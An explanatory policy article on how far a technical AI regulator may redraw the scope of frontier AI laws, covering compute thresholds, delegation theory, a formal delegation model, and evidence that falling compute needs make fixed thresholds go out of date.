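# How much discretion a technical AI regulator should have to redraw its own scope

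## What does it mean for a regulator to redraw its own scope?

The scope of a law is the set of models, companies or activities to which its rules apply. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly set their scope with a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Because the technology changes faster than legislatures pass laws, some AI laws give a government agency a scope power, the authority to change the scope without a new law. Lawmakers disagree about how far this power should extend.

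Suppose a law covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company then builds a model with a tenth as much computation, and testers find that it gives as much help with a biological weapon as any model the law covers. The law does not apply to this model, and the question is who may extend the law to cover it.

The legislature can always change a law's scope by amending it. Anyone else can do so only if the law allows it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, uses a numerical threshold that no state agency can change. The California Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but can only send the legislature recommendations. In the European Union, the AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to place a single model under the Act's extra rules for the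 most powerful models even if that model falls below the numerical threshold, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

### Statutes, agencies and rules

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and an agency is a government body, such as the US Department of Commerce, that carries out statutes. Statutes rarely settle every detail, and Congress often leaves the rest to an agency by granting it power to make rules. This grant of power is a delegation. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a rule as an agency statement "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". A rule that rests on a delegation can bind companies just as a statute does. Congress can still repeal the rule or take the power back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*.

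A federal agency normally has to go through notice and comment before a rule can bind anyone. It publishes a proposal, gives the public time to respond (typically at least 30 days), considers the comments, and publishes a final rule with its responses. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites agency estimates that the whole process takes between six months and more than four years. An agency may skip the process for good cause, or when it issues guidance that only explains how it reads the law.

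A law's definitions usually set its scope. Only the legislature can rewrite a statutory definition, but an agency can replace a definition in its own rule by making another rule. The two kinds of definition are often used together. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The order was not a statute, but it similarly combined a general definition with technical details left to an agency. It described "dual-use foundation models" as broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, and told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the reporting threshold was more than 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological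 sequence data.

### Compute and thresholds

The operations in these definitions are simple sums. Training a model takes an enormous number of them, and engineers measure the total, called training compute, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Under SB 53, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material change the developer makes.

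A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Capability is hard to measure, and nobody can measure it until the model exists. Most laws therefore define the frontier by training compute, which tends to rise with capability and which a developer can estimate before training starts. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for danger, and either proxy can fail, as with the small but dangerous model in the example above.

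Any line that marks the limit of a regulator's scope is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. The quantity (the metric) and the value are separate choices, so a legislature can let a regulator change the value but not the metric.

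### Five ways in which scope moves

The simplest way for a regulator to change its scope is to change the compute threshold. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold for the most powerful models when technological developments require it. The rest of the definition stays the same, so developers can immediately see how the change affects them. But lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in every harmless model between the two thresholds along with any dangerous one. Sexton, relying on the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025, while only a handful had probably passed 10^26.

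An agency that can redefine a term in a law can change what kind of thing the law covers, as well as how much it covers. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by rule, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee (2025) wrote in its analysis of the later text that legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns.

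A regulator may also bring a single model or company into its scope, or exempt one, without moving the line for everybody else. In AI, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU line, and it can also grant exemptions above it. A developer whose model crosses 10^25 has to notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. In American law, such a decision would usually be an order, which settles a particular matter, and notice and comment would not apply by default.

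In reinterpretation, the agency announces what it takes an unclear word in the statute to mean, and the text of the law stays the same. The EU AI Act, for example, imposes basic duties on every "general-purpose AI model". In a working paper in early 2025, the Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model belongs in that group, and its final guidelines in July raised the figure to 10^23. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the two documents. The threshold rose tenfold in a few months without any change to the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

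Redefining a term and reinterpreting it can look identical, but an agency redefines a term when the legislature has expressly authorized it to define that term, and reinterprets it when the legislature has not. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a US energy statute that covered "small electric motors" but did not expressly authorize the Department of Energy to define them further. In 2010 the department issued a rule classifying motors of up to 3 horsepower as small. The manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small". A phrase like "frontier model" is just as open to that kind of argument.

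A government can also regulate a model with a power that the legislature granted for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology, against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to suspend access for everyone except US nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Bloomberg Government, in *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), called this an "unprecedented use of export control laws", because the department applied rules about transferring technology to the mere use of a model. Shortly before, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI, as Axios noted in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic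 crackdown* (2026). The government lifted the access ban after several weeks.

### What makes a scope power wide or narrow

Two statutes can both let the regulator "update the definition" yet grant it very different amounts of power. Six features account for most of the difference.

| Feature | Narrower power | Wider power |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The regulator may only add models, or only release them | It may do either |
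| Choice of metric | It may reset a number | It may replace the measure itself |
| Criteria | The statute lists what it must consider | It relies on its own judgment |
| Procedure | It must publish a proposal and answer comments first | It may act at once |
| Duration | The change lapses unless the regulator renews it | The change stands until someone repeals it |
| Review | A court or legislature can readily undo the change | Outsiders have little means of undoing it |

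A one-way power lets a regulator change its scope in only one direction. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let a Commerce Department official raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department choose whatever "set of technical conditions" it thought right, so the department could have replaced compute with test results as the metric. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change only the amount of compute. This difference matters most when a new technique makes small training runs dangerous, because an agency that controls only the compute threshold can respond only by lowering it for everyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts the available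 metrics into four groups, based on the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of building the model (including compute), the model's test results, and its impact (such as the number of users). It calls for some mechanism for changing the metrics as well as their values.

A statute can give a regulator strict criteria for changing its scope, or almost none. SB 53 lists what the Department of Technology must weigh in its recommendations, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A legislature could impose the same list on an agency with power to decide. At the other extreme, Van Arsdale and Frazier cite the federal pesticide statute, in which a "pest" includes any organism that "the Administrator declares to be a pest".

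Congress can also choose an intermediate procedure, such as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. Duration raises a practical problem because an agency may miss its deadline. SB 1047 would have given the agency responsibility for setting the compute figures on January 1, 2027, but kept the original figures in force if the agency had no rule ready. As for review, the Congressional Research Service notes that US courts can vacate a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's statutory authority, and that Congress has a fast-track procedure for overturning rules.

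### Covering too little and covering too much

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a scope definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that don't need regulating, given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be included. Both tests depend on the objective, so nobody can show that a law's scope is wrong without being able to state what the law is for.

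Let D be the set of models that the law's purpose calls for covering, and S the set that it does cover. The under-inclusive error is the models in D but not in S, and the over-inclusive error is the models in S but not in D. Lowering a compute threshold can add models to S but cannot remove any, so it can shrink the under-inclusive error but not the over-inclusive one. Raising the threshold does the reverse.

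In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado describes over-inclusion as a "compliance tax" that makes developers pay for audits and reports on models that pose no catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion instead leaves the public exposed to the systems the law was meant to catch. A poor metric can produce both errors at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a threshold based on headcount could miss a small company with a powerful model, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying AI out.

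SB 1047 shows that a law's scope can depend heavily on whether its criteria are joined by "or" or "and". The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *or* if it used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. The second criterion guarded against covering too little as training became more efficient. The final version required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million, which guarded against covering too much as computing became cheaper.

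The May version would probably have caught the small, dangerous model from the opening example without anyone using a scope power. But someone would still have had to decide what counted as similar performance. Schuett's requirements for a legal definition include precision and flexibility, which conflict here because 10^26 is precise but goes out of date, while "similar performance" keeps up with the technology but leaves its exact reach to whoever interprets it.

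### Scope and substance

A law's scope determines whom it covers, and its substance determines what they must do. Schuett divides scope further into what the law regulates, who has to comply, where it applies, and from when. Disputes over AI thresholds are mostly about the first two.

The Commission's guidelines contain decisions about both scope and substance. On scope, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. On substance, such a company has to document only its own changes and new training data.

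California's latest proposals mostly concern the substance of regulation rather than its scope. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the state's recommendations for independent safety testing, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendation that baseline standards should apply to "all AI companies" is about scope. The legislature could accept either that recommendation or the shutdown power without the other.

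The effect of a scope decision depends on the agency's other powers. If a law requires only a published safety report, a developer whose model is brought within scope just has to publish one. If legislators later add a shutdown power but leave the scope power unchanged, the same decision means the developer could lose its product.

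## Why would a legislature let a regulator move the line?

Who makes a scope decision matters more when the decision can cost a developer more. A legislature that leaves the decision to an agency gets a line drawn by people who understand the technology, but it gives up some control over where the line goes. Political scientists and economists have studied this tradeoff for decades, mostly in older fields such as air quality and trade, and their results are relevant to current arguments about AI.

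### The case for a wide power

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have given a new federal agency unusually wide control over its own scope. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2024) goes through the text clause by clause. The bill would have sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. A system trained with less than 10^24 operations would start in the lowest tier and face no restrictions. A high-concern system would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of its weights (the numbers that training produces) and deployment.

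The compute figures in the bill were starting points. The bill defined a low-concern system as one without any capability likely to pose a major security risk, and "initially" used the 10^24 figure as a proxy for that definition. The head of the agency could change the technical thresholds by rule as training became more efficient, and had to review the high-concern thresholds every year. A system could also change tier during training. Developers had to test medium-concern systems monthly, and if one scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, they had to stop, report the result and apply for permits.

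One argument for this much flexibility is expertise. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, observe that an agency can employ specialists to run tests and gather data far more easily than 535 members of Congress and their staff can. They add that a congressional committee has less incentive to study a problem, because it must still persuade the full chamber, which may alter its proposal, while an agency can turn what it learns directly into a rule.

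Another argument is that legislatures rarely pass new statutes. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, use "drift" to describe how a fixed law's effects can change as the world does. A legislature that needs a supermajority to act will often fail to correct drift. Callander and Krehbiel's mathematical model shows that agency discretion can make up for much of this gridlock, even though critics object to gridlock and to discretion when each is considered separately. A compute threshold is an obvious candidate for drift because developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations each year.

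People who want less regulation can also favor giving a regulator wide power to change its scope. Maldonado, who worries about the cost of covering harmless models, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with industry. Mowshowitz noticed that the model bill's annual review covered only whether the thresholds were adequate, and thought the agency should also have to consider whether they were still necessary.

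### The case for a narrow power

The oldest objection is that delegation weakens voters' consent to the law. Epstein and O'Halloran, who disagree, quote the legal scholar David Schoenbrod's complaint that delegation "severs the link between the legislator's vote and the law". Suppose Congress passes a law on frontier AI and the agency later extends it to university laboratories. A voter who objects to the extension cannot find a member of Congress who voted for it. The objection is especially strong when the agency sets the law's scope, because who has to obey a law is among the most basic choices in it.

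Epstein and O'Halloran reply that detailed statutes can serve narrow interests just as well. Congress left little to any agency in the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 and wrote the tariff rates into the text, but the industries themselves largely supplied the numbers. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that putting a number in a statute is enough to make it more democratic. It does not quite answer Schoenbrod's point, because voters could at least see who had voted for Smoot-Hawley.

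A movable line also makes the law harder to predict. A developer wants to know which rules will apply before it commits a great deal of money to a training run whose results it can't yet know. Mowshowitz, who takes the risks of AI seriously, still worried that under the model bill a company could build an expensive system and then fail to get permission to deploy it. The agency would also have scored applicants partly on reputation, which a government could use to exclude newcomers or companies it disliked. Mowshowitz saw no clean solution, because developers can game precise rules unless the rules are very strict, and flexible rules require the public to trust whoever applies them. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint".

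These objections were about permits, but they also apply to scope. The Trump administration's 2026 framework for government access to new models is an extreme case. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that the administration had not released the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Londono (2026) argues more generally in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression.

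Protecting small firms is a reason to restrict which way a regulator can move the threshold, but a poor reason to deny it the power to move the threshold at all. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually catch smaller companies that may be unable to comply. A regulator could prevent this by raising the threshold, if the law lets it. But a regulator that could also lower the threshold could catch those companies sooner. The FRONTIER Act would prevent that by letting the regulator only raise the threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this one-way power applies to the bill's revenue and spending thresholds as well as its compute threshold.

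### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of the trouble may come from regulating models at all. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that a law should cover large AI developers instead of drawing lines between their models. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which gives better answers when it uses more computing power after a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Updating the training threshold would not solve this problem, because training compute had become a worse guide to what a model could do.

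Someone also has to decide what counts as training compute. Developers now train models partly on data that other models generate, and the compute used to generate that data could count or not. When a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, the repeated work could count once or twice. If a model keeps learning after release, perhaps all of its later use should count. An agency that controls these definitions can greatly change which models are regulated without changing the numerical threshold.

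A legislature might instead let the agency regulate any model that shows dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, at a time when the public depends on developers to find them. These capabilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Regulation would cover the developer's whole operation, including how it guards algorithmic secrets and screens employees. They compare this with banking, where American law often regulates the institution, and contrast it with medicines, where regulators approve individual drugs. A lapse inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky,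 whereas a pill usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

This approach reduces but does not remove the need for a scope power. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the spending figure would need occasional changes, but they expect fewer than a compute threshold would need. They also think generalist legislators can follow company spending more easily than training methods. If they are right, the legislature could keep more of the decision for itself.

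A company might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be easy to notice. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, including models that cost little to build. The law would cover a small model that helps with a biological weapon if a billion-dollar developer had trained it, but would miss an identical model from a startup.

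Ball's proposal for private governance would make participation voluntary, so nobody would have to decide which companies must join. The government would authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The weakness is that a developer with little fear of lawsuits, or little hope of passing, could stay out. Another voluntary arrangement, which the White House and leading AI companies announced in October 2026, covers only the companies that sign it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step.

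The FRONTIER Act also uses private bodies, licensing independent organizations to assess developers' safety frameworks. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this approach because it spares Congress from writing detailed technical standards into law. That gives flexibility over what developers must do, but the bill still needs thresholds to determine which developers it covers, and therefore someone to adjust them.

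### When Congress delegates

Epstein and O'Halloran compare delegation to a firm's decision to make a part or buy it. Congress can write the details itself, which takes time and expertise, or have an agency write them and risk a result it dislikes. Congress has good reason to delegate airline safety, because it is highly technical, nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and failures are easy to see. It has more reason to write tax policy itself, because members value the chance to grant tax breaks. AI thresholds are technical, like airline safety, but people disagree about the goal, and a badly placed threshold might go unnoticed for years.

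The theory was tested on 257 major federal laws passed between 1947 and 1992. Each law's score starts as the share of its main provisions that give discretion to the executive branch. The score is then reduced according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contains, such as time limits, reporting duties and public hearings. If half of a law's provisions delegate authority and the law contains 7 of the 14 constraints, its score is 0.5 − (7/14 × 0.5), or 0.25.

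The average score was only 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and many of these dealt with taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. Nine laws scored above 0.5. Environmental and health laws were prominent among those with high scores, including the 1966 amendments to the Clean Air Act at 0.57. Congress delegated about as much throughout the period but attached more constraints over time. Half the laws put a time limit on some delegated authority, and 79% contained rulemaking requirements beyond the standard ones.

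Distrust and complexity both affected how much discretion Congress gave the executive. When the president's party did not control both chambers, laws gave about 4 percentage points less discretion, more than a fifth of the average. Laws from committees that dealt with more complex subjects gave more. The main measure of complexity was the number of hearings a committee held, and 24 extra hearings per Congress, a typical difference between committees, went with roughly 2 more percentage points of discretion.

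The hearings measure is questionable because committees also hold hearings on subjects that are merely controversial. The scoring is a bigger weakness here, because it gives every major provision equal weight, so a power to redefine whom a law covers counts no more than a power to award a grant. The study is good evidence that Congress adjusts delegation to circumstances and seldom delegates without conditions. It cannot show how much power over scope Congress should give a regulator, because its authors assume that members delegate in whatever way helps them win reelection.

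Epstein and O'Halloran also describe a middle option between a fixed rule and full discretion. For example, a statute might let an agency set farm price supports anywhere between 60% and 90% of a benchmark price. A simple economic model shows when such limits help.

### A model of the choice

In a simplified example, the line can sit anywhere on a scale from 0, where it covers few AI models, to 1, where it covers many. The right position, x, depends on technical facts that the legislature does not know when it writes the law, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator will learn x but would like to set the line at x + b, which is too high by a fixed amount b. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the actual line and x, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

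If the legislature fixes the line itself, its best choice is the middle of the scale, 1/2. Its average loss is then the integral of (x − 1/2)^2 from 0 to 1, which equals 1/12, or about 0.083. If the regulator has full discretion, it always sets the line too far out by b, and the loss is b^2.

The legislature can also let the regulator choose any line up to a cap, c. The regulator then picks x + b when that is below the cap, and c when it is not. The cap therefore matters only when x lies between c − b and 1. The best cap is the one that is right on average in those cases, so it sits at their midpoint:

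c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

This cap takes effect when x is above 1 − 2b. Below that point, the loss is b^2 with probability 1 − 2b, which contributes b^2(1 − 2b) to the average. Above it, x ranges from b below the cap to b above it, and integrating the squared distance over that range gives 2b^3/3. The total is b^2 − 4b^3/3. This holds as long as b is less than 1/2. When b reaches 1/2, the best cap also falls to 1/2, and the legislature gains nothing from the regulator's discretion.

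| Rule | Average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fixed at 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | b^2 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Discretion up to 1 − b | b^2 − 4b^3/3 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

When b = 0.2, even a regulator with full discretion does better than a fixed line, and capping that discretion removes about a quarter of the remaining loss. When b = 0.3, full discretion does worse than a fixed line, but capped discretion still does better than either.

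Bengt Holmström introduced this kind of problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ian Ball and Xin Gao, 2023), he proved that in the setting above the legislature can do no better than offer a single unbroken range of choices. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) found that when the regulator's bias varies with the facts, a range is still best unless the bias varies too sharply. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions for a range to be best and shows that they hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

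Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for discretion. If the right line could lie anywhere on a scale twice as long, the loss from a fixed line would quadruple to 1/3, while the loss from full discretion would still be b^2. A legislature that has little idea where the line should be in three years can gain a lot from a regulator that will know, even a noticeably biased one.

If the legislature knows which way the regulator leans, it should put a limit on that side. The FRONTIER Act's one-way power resembles such a limit, but in the model a one-way power works well only if the law starts with wide coverage. With b = 0.2, a law that starts at 0.8 and lets the regulator move the line only inward is equivalent to the best cap and loses 0.029. A law that starts at 1/2 with the same power loses 0.056, which is better than a fixed line but worse than full discretion, because the regulator cannot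 respond when the right line is beyond 1/2.

A one-sided cap is harder to justify if the legislature cannot tell which way the regulator leans. A regulator that wants to set the line 0.2 too far in will never want to go above 0.8, so a cap there does not affect it. If both directions are equally likely, the cap reduces the average loss only from 0.040 to 0.035. Adding a lower limit at 0.2 reduces it to 0.029 whichever way the regulator leans. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a simple cap can still be best when the legislature is unsure of the regulator's preferences, if it minds large errors much more than small ones. But the legislature has to know whether the danger is a line set too far in or too far out before it can rely on one limit.

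### What the model leaves out

This model assumes that the regulator already knows where the line should be, but a real regulator has to find out, and Ball and Gao show that this changes the best design. An agency with little control over the decision has little reason to do research, so it can make sense to allow more discretion than would be best in the model. It can even help to forbid the choices near the one the agency would make without research, because that makes guessing less attractive. California's Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, may have less reason to investigate than an agency that could make those changes itself.

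Squared distance also gives equal weight to errors in both directions. Someone who thinks missing a catastrophic model is much worse than burdening a harmless one would set the cap further out, and someone with the opposite view would set it further in. Much of the disagreement over scope powers is probably about which error is worse, and better information about regulators would not settle it.

The model also assumes that the regulator can move the line at once. A federal rule can take years, and the right line may move again in that time. Companies can then sue. An agency that expects a lawsuit may choose a line it can easily defend over one it thinks is right, and a court may still strike the rule down.

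The model also holds the bias b constant, but granting the power may change it. The more a scope decision is worth to companies, the harder they will lobby the agency that makes it. The political scientist Theodore Lowi, whom Epstein and O'Halloran discuss, feared that agencies with open-ended mandates would end up serving the organized groups that pressed them hardest. Officials also have their own motives, which may conflict. Wanting a larger budget could lead them to widen the agency's scope, while hoping for a job in the industry could lead them to narrow it.

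An election can reverse a regulator's bias. Terry Moe, another political scientist, argued that today's majority writes detailed instructions partly to keep future governments from using an agency in ways the majority would oppose, even though the detail makes the agency worse at its job. So a legislature that trusts the current regulator might still refuse it broad power to change its own scope, because a later president's appointees will inherit that power.

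## How fast does a fixed definition of frontier AI go out of date?

A legislature loses more by keeping control of the definition of frontier AI if that definition goes out of date quickly. Recent evidence suggests that compute thresholds go out of date within a few years at most. A threshold can also fail in both directions at once, missing new models that match the most capable ones of two years ago while covering more and more models that are far from the frontier.

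### Why laws count operations

Lawmakers could have chosen other technical measures that developers can count objectively, such as a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) or the size of its training dataset. But according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, training compute follows performance more closely than either and is difficult to manipulate.

The 10^26 threshold was more arbitrary. Maldonado argues that it has no strong technical basis, noting that no model on the market had used that much compute when President Biden's order introduced it in 2023. Even in 2024, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. The threshold singled out models that might have unfamiliar capabilities, which made sense as long as bigger training runs were the main way to produce them.

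A law that uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, is especially likely to stop serving its purpose. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. But the link between compute and capability would weaken even if no developer tried to avoid regulation, because compute is expensive and every developer wants to get more capability from it.

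### How quickly the need for compute falls

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. A capability that took C operations at the start then takes C/r^t after t years. If r is 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 takes about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, a ninth as many. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover a 2026 model that reached the capability with that much compute.

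For some time, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress in large language models was threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three similar figures, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

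Newer estimates are mostly higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, looks at the least training compute any model had used to reach each level of capability. It measures how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

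| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 in 2024 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If the right threshold fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 1.7 during a six-month federal rulemaking and by a factor of 81 during a four-year one. If it fell tenfold a year, those factors would be about 3 and 10,000.

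All these estimates are based on little data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models reach top scores on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) too quickly for anyone to follow a long trend. Fitting a line through a handful of models can produce absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Ho's earlier work assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks that several-fold a year is likely, because different methods give rates of that size.

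Efficiency improvements may also help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds more generally, small runs become dangerous more slowly than the headline rates suggest, and a regulator should lower the threshold more slowly too. The experiment is weak evidence about the frontier, though, because its runs were far smaller than those that AI laws cover.

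Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, gave more direct evidence in December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, passed 10^26 and that several of its Opus models did not.

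California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, so models below it are not frontier models under either law. Anthropic has an interest here because it has argued since June 2026 for a 10^25 threshold for large developers, but it also disclosed that many of its own best models fall outside the existing definitions. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

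Lowering the threshold would bring such models back into scope, but it cannot work forever. As *The Closing Window* (2026) explains, falling compute needs eventually let people train dangerous models on small clusters of chips that no government monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one, regulating by compute would probably be infeasible.

### Capability that the count misses

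After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. SB 53 counts the computing operations used in this stage the same as any others, even if they add much more capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on this later stage of training for a smaller model.

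A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If a law counts only the compute used to train the small model itself, two models with nearly the same abilities can differ by more than a factor of 30 in counted compute. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026, Maldonado notes. Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of the amount used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

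Compute used at the time of answering is the hardest case for a training threshold because it involves no training. A model can use it to reason for longer, as o1 does, or to write many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of producing capability at the frontier today. If a lawmaker added a second threshold for the compute used on answers, the same efficiency gains would erode it, since next year's model will need less compute to give an equally good answer.

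### The same line covers more models every year

The largest training runs keep growing, even as the compute needed for any given capability falls. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year. A fixed compute threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models will therefore cover many ordinary ones.

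The mid-2025 count of models above 10^25 comes from Epoch AI, which had identified 33 and could not confidently rule out another 22. Its researchers searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads. When a developer had published too little information, the researchers often estimated a model's compute from its test scores. When they tried this on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above a threshold, so a regulator would need the developers' own figures.

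In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that, if past trends continued, about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its slower and faster scenarios put the 2027 figure at about 10 and about 80. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance and training time, and assumed that other models would be spread out below it much as they had been since 2010. The forecast covers only notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. When the forecast was made, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23, and only 156 of them were notable.

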